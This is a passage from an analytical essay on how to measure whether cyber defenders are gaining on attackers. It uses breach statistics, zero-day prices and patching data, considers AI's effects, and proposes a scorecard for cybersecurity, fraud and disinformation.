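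Measures of threat had mostly improved. Dwell time and ransomware revenue had fallen, and about 25% fewer breaches depended on tricking someone. Measures of vulnerability had improved too. Veracode, which scans software for flaws, found that 52% of applications had none of the most critical kinds of web flaw in 2025, up from 32% in 2020. Cobalt, which tests clients' defenses by attacking them, reported that the median time to repair serious flaws fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 in 2024.

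Cyentia's counts of incidents and losses show that consequences had mostly grown, and Healey and Jain found no solid data on deaths. In *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, Schneier (2025) summed up the verdict as "we're doing better than we think", though the damage had not lessened.

### Signs that point both ways

Healey, Jain and Dab (2024), in *Is Defense Winning?*, an earlier presentation of the project, concede that many of the propositions are ambiguous on their own, but argue that they have meaning in groups. Whether they do depends on how much more likely each sign is when defenders are gaining:

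likelihood ratio = chance of the sign if defenders are gaining / chance of the sign if attackers are gaining

Suppose a rise in zero-days is 80% likely whether attackers or defenders are gaining. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the rise is not evidence for either side. Ratios multiply when signs are independent, so ten such signs still give 1. Three independent signs that are each twice as likely if defenders are gaining give a ratio of 8, which turns even odds into odds of 8 to 1 that defenders are gaining.

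Healey and Jain count it as good news that the average time to exploit fell from 63 days to five, because faster patching may have forced attackers to hurry. Most people read the fall as bad news. If the time had risen instead, analysts could have credited defenders with gaining more time to patch. An indicator that can be read as good news whichever way it moves has a ratio close to 1.

Two ambiguous measures can be informative together. The number of zero-days in use could rise because attackers need them more or because they have become cheaper to find, and the price of zero-days helps distinguish these explanations.

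| Zero-days in use | Price | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More | Higher | Attackers need them more, perhaps because easier routes have closed |
| More | Lower | Zero-days have become cheaper to find |
| Fewer | Higher | Software has become harder to break |
| Fewer | Lower | Attackers need them less, perhaps because stolen passwords are enough |

Healey and colleagues propose an index that would track the price of a basket of similar zero-days, much as the consumer price index tracks groceries and rent. They cite Crowdfense, a company that buys such flaws. Its price for a way to take over an iPhone without any action by the owner rose from $3 million in 2019 to $5 million in 2024, or about 35% after inflation. This increase and the growing number of zero-days that Google observed fit the first row of the table. But the price is for one kind of attack from one buyer, and the data predate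 the AI models of 2026. If those models have made zero-days cheap, the price should now be falling.

### How intruders get in

In Verizon's 2026 report, exploited flaws were the most common way into a network for the first time in the report's 19 editions. The 2026 figures come from 19,905 breaches. Orlando (2026), in *What the Verizon DBIR tells us about how breaches happen in 2026*, attributes part of the change to a new category, pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story, often over the phone, to get access.

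| Entry route | 2025 report | 2026 report | 2026 without the new category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws | 20% | 31% | 31% |
| Phishing | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Stolen or guessed passwords | 22% | 13% | 16% |
| Pretexting | – | 6% | – |

Under the old definitions, phishing and passwords together account for 32% of breaches, about as many as exploited flaws. The four routes in the 2026 report cover only 66% of breaches, so the comparison leaves out about a third. Orlando works for Push Security, which sells protection against password theft and so benefits if readers keep worrying about passwords, but readers can check the arithmetic themselves.

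The rise in exploited flaws could mean that companies closed off easier ways in, for instance by requiring a second proof of identity at login. It could also mean that flaws became easier to exploit, or that companies fell behind on fixing them.

There is no sign in Verizon's data that the password route has closed. Break-ins through it fell as a share of breaches, but the total number of breaches nearly doubled, so the count rose from at most about 2,700 in the 2025 report (22% of 12,195 breaches) to about 3,200 in the 2026 report, using the old definition. Verizon's contributors change, so these counts don't show that password theft grew worldwide. Intruders also abused passwords or other credentials at some stage of 39% of breaches, because someone who enters through a flaw may still need a password to go further.

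Sophos (2026) traced 67% of its 2025 cases to compromised identity, which includes guessed passwords, phishing and stolen login tokens. Most of its cases come from smaller organizations, where intruders may use different methods. The two companies may also classify the same break-in differently.

Slow patching is the explanation for the rise with the most direct support, since organizations took longer to patch and had about 50% more critical flaws to fix. Exploitation may also have become easier, but AI flaw-finding can't explain much of the rise because, as Help Net Security points out, the data end before attackers' use of AI to find flaws took off in 2026.

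### What another year of data did to the optimism

The propositions make it possible to check the 2025 verdict against later figures.

| What one would see if defenders were gaining | Evidence in July 2025 | Evidence since |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders catch intruders sooner | Median dwell time fell from 416 days (2011) to 11 (2024) | 14 days in 2025 |
| Fewer breaches rely on human error or deception | Breaches that relied on deception fell about 25% | Breaches with any human element rose from 60% to 62% |
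| Organizations repair flaws faster | From 112 days to 37, for flaws found in tests | From 32 days to 43, for flaws known to be under attack |
| Ransomware gangs earn less | Revenue fell 35% in 2024 | Revenue fell another 8% in 2025 |
| Fewer attacks hit many victims at once | No trend given | Breaches involving a supplier or other third party rose from 30% to 48% |
| Losses fall | Only insurance payouts for catastrophes were clearly falling | Losses reported to the FBI rose 26% in 2025 |

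Only the ransomware row still clearly supports the optimists, and a revision of the 2025 total could erase the 8% fall it shows. The other rows are weaker evidence against the optimists than they seem. Longer dwell times probably reflect more espionage cases, and the two repair figures cover different flaws. The third-party measure covers software as well as services, so part of its rise may come from counting the same exploited flaws twice.

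Project Glasswing is another reason to doubt the good news about software. Anthropic's partners quickly found thousands of serious flaws, many of them in some of the world's most carefully tested programs. A scanner such as Veracode's mainly finds the kinds of flaw it was built to recognize, so its results show that common mistakes have become rarer but are little help in estimating how many flaws a better search tool could still find.

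### The Red Queen reply

Healey and Jain suggest why the damage stays high even as attackers' work gets harder. When defenders raise the cost of attacking, they drive the weakest criminals out of business and the more capable ones remain. Defenders then have to keep improving just to hold level. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

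In patching, for example, organizations proactively fixed 63.7 million cases of a flaw on a machine in 2025, about 30% more than the year before, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026). But the number of cases rose 78%, from 296 million to 527 million, so proactive fixes covered about 12% of cases, down from about 17%. In Qualys' data, fixes of every kind also fell behind.

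If the Red Queen reply is right, flat losses don't mean that spending on defense was wasted. Suppose criminals double their attempts while defenders halve the success rate. Losses stay the same, but they would have doubled if the defenders had done nothing. Analysts who track only losses would miss this, so they also need to estimate attempts.

The reply fits any result, since if damage falls, defenders are winning, and if it doesn't, attackers must have adapted. To be testable, it needs a prediction of its own, such as that small gangs will disappear while a few skilled ones grow. AI could have the opposite effect by letting unskilled newcomers in. If the number of gangs grew and their methods became cruder, the damage would need an explanation other than the Red Queen effect.

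Verizon's 2026 report offers a little evidence on this, in an analysis of 793 malicious users whom Anthropic had acted against. For the typical piece of malware they developed with AI, 55 known examples already did the same job, and less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware involved rare techniques. These users look more like people copying established methods than elite survivors inventing new ones. But the analysis doesn't show how skilled they were without AI, and elite groups may be better at avoiding detection.

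### What would make a scorecard credible

Healey and Jain knew much of the data when they published their propositions. A stricter test would set the predictions before the data came in, including the size of the change and the date for checking it. For example, an analyst could write in January that defenders are gaining ground in patching only if fewer than 30% of the cases in Qualys' data are still open four weeks after CISA lists a flaw, compared with 35% in the latest figures. A drop to 34% would then not count as a success.

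The analyst also needs a rule for when to give no answer. Mengesha and colleagues abstain if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or if experts can't agree. They grade estimates by source, with direct measurement best, then a combination of partial sources, then expert judgment. Their confidence in a conclusion is only as high as in its weakest part, so an excellent count of losses doesn't make up for a guess about the number of attacks.

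Publishers have to keep their definitions the same or, in the year they change one, report results under both versions. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a change in the numbers comes from the new definition or a real trend. The 16% figure for password break-ins let readers make this distinction when Verizon added a new category.

Every count also needs a denominator. Healey and Jain hope that incidents will one day fall even as people connect more devices, just as some economies now grow while emitting less carbon dioxide. Mengesha and colleagues call a problem "mitigating" if exposure grows while the harm per exposure falls, and "escalating" if the harm per exposure rises and exposure isn't shrinking. A problem is "concentrating" if fewer people are exposed but each suffers more, and "receding" if neither exposure nor harm per exposure is rising. Total harm can rise even while a problem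 is mitigating, so a scorecard should show the total next to the label.

#### Strong defenders, weak defenders and costs

Healey and colleagues place the balance between attackers and defenders on a scale. At one end, even advanced defenders struggle to prevent basic attacks. At the other, attackers have great difficulty achieving simple goals even against poorly resourced organizations. Because the two ends describe different defenders, a single position on the scale can't represent both. A scorecard could instead record each year whether the best defenders stop basic attacks and whether the weakest do. A single average would hide how the odds for large and small firms have diverged in Cyentia's data.

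Most published measures leave out cost. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that the best AI models may become too expensive for defenders to use to protect everything they own, while attackers can still afford to use them on a few targets. Suppose a thorough check of one system costs $100. A company with 5,000 systems would pay $500,000 to check them all, and a criminal who tries 50 would pay $5,000. If the price fell to $1, the company would still pay 100 times as much as the criminal, but it could check everything for $5,000.

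A useful scorecard would therefore track both the cost of full coverage relative to a typical security budget and the attacker's cost per success. The warning applies less to software makers, because searching a popular program for flaws once can protect everyone who installs the fix.

#### Early signs and late ones

Laboratory results are available earlier than data on losses. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that capability tests identify dangers but only partly show how often they will occur, because attackers face practical obstacles, and that the harm from each capability varies widely. Averaging a test score with a loss figure would therefore produce a number with no clear meaning.

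The order in which the measures change can still be useful. A new capability should show up first in tests, then in attempted attacks, then in intrusions and finally in insurance claims. In late 2026, an open-weight model matched the best restricted models of a few months earlier on some tests. If that affects real attacks, decoy computers should record more attempts within months, while insurance claims may take a year or more to settle. If attempts stay flat for a year, the test results were a poor guide to the danger.

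#### What AI itself changed

All these measures could change for reasons unrelated to AI. When direct evidence is missing, researchers can ask experts to estimate AI's effect. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) breaks nine kinds of attack into parts and uses a Delphi study, which collects expert judgments in rounds, to estimate how much AI changes them. It also experiments with using language models in place of the experts.

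General opinion surveys are weaker evidence. In one that Cybersecurity Dive reported, 57% of experts said AI was helping attackers more than defenders in the near term, yet more than eight in ten thought it would very likely improve every defensive capability they were asked about. Officials and executives quoted in *Don't let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn* (Geller, 2026) considered simple attacks far more consequential than anything AI was doing. These views are compatible, because AI can help attackers more than defenders and still cause a small part of the damage. Experts also read many of the same company reports, so agreement among them adds little evidence.

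### Where better data could come from

Healey and Jain write that the world spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on shifting the advantage to defenders, and less than 0.01% of that on measuring whether the spending works. The sponsors of the National Academies study asked which metrics could track attacker–defender advantage, "given the current lack of reliable metrics for cybersecurity". The resulting publication doesn't supply a scorecard, and the study's terms ruled out formal recommendations. It does say that progress will depend on improved measurement and on frameworks, standards and testing facilities that government and industry share.

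Mandatory reports would reduce the dependence on what companies choose to reveal. Mengesha and colleagues say existing rules on AI incidents won't fill the gap. Under the EU's AI Act, reports of serious incidents go to different authorities that have no duty to combine or publish them. Laws in California and, from 2027, New York cover only a handful of leading AI developers and the most serious events. An ordinary break-in that used AI would not appear in any of these reports. To collect the missing information, general breach-reporting forms could include a question about whether investigators found evidence of AI use, and what kind. Healey and Jain also want the US government to publish how often it declares a "significant cyber incident".

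Random samples can include victims who report nothing. If the events are rare, though, either the sample has to be very large or researchers have to examine each member closely, for example by searching randomly chosen networks for hidden intruders.

Researchers know how many decoy systems they set up, so they can calculate the share that attackers break into. Suppose they put 1,000 decoys online, half fully patched and half a month behind on patches. If attackers break into 5 of the first group and 60 of the second, prompt patching prevents about 92% of the break-ins that a month's delay would allow. Repeating the test every year would show whether a month's delay was becoming more dangerous. Decoys mostly attract criminals who scan the whole internet, though, so they reveal little about spies who pick one target.

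Giving firms access to an AI tool in stages can show what it does for defenders. The Glasswing study had to compare large companies such as Microsoft with very different Chinese firms, because Anthropic chose who got the model first. A developer with 300 applicants and room to admit 100 every three months could instead choose the order at random. Any difference between the groups during the wait would then come from the tool or from chance. Successful attacks are too rare to compare over three months, so researchers would have to count something more frequent, such as the known flaws each firm had left unfixed. To measure what AI does for attackers, researchers could have professional testers attack similar networks with and without it, since they can't assign tools to criminals at random.

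Independent auditors with access to a company's raw records could also confirm what its product counted as an attack, recalculate the trend for customers present in both years, and list any measures the company stopped publishing. Customers' names could stay private. Banks' fraud records and social media companies' view counts need the same checks, since outsiders can't verify either.

### One scorecard for three domains

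The table below applies these rules to all three domains. It has no total, because an average could show defenders winning when two easy measures improved but losses rose. A reasonable rule would be to say defenders are gaining in a domain only if at least one early measure and one measure of harm, taken from separate data, both improve. If only one improves, the trend should be called unclear.

| Domain and measure | What a defender gain would look like | Main distortion | Best source |
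|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity: race margin | Defenders stop a larger share of intruders before they reach their objective | Nobody records the intruders who were never caught | Case records with both times, plus staged break-ins |
| Cybersecurity: flaws exploited within a month of disclosure | The number falls, though firms use more software | Evidence arrives late, and rules for listing flaws change | Exploited-flaw catalogs, checked after equal waiting times |
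| Cybersecurity: cases still unpatched after four weeks | The share falls at small firms as well as large ones | Medians that leave out unfixed flaws | Scans of the same organizations every year |
| Cybersecurity: incidents and losses per firm | Both fall, in each size group | New disclosure laws, and a few enormous losses | Mandatory reports and settled insurance claims |
| Fraud: losses per amount paid | Authorized and unauthorized losses both fall | Victims who tell nobody, and refund rules that change reporting | Bank records, checked against random-sample surveys |
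| Fraud: cloned voices that get past checks | Banks accept fewer fakes without refusing more real customers | Staged calls may be easier to spot than real ones | Tests that banks run on their own staff and software |
| Disinformation: false content as a share of views | The share falls under an unchanged method | The choice of topics, and honest mistakes | Repeated random samples, weighted by views |
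| Disinformation: detection lag | Investigators find campaigns before they spread | Campaigns that nobody finds | Dated case records from platforms and AI companies |
| Disinformation: belief in true and false stories | People reject more false stories and no more true ones | Politics and changes in the news business | Repeated surveys that include both kinds of story |
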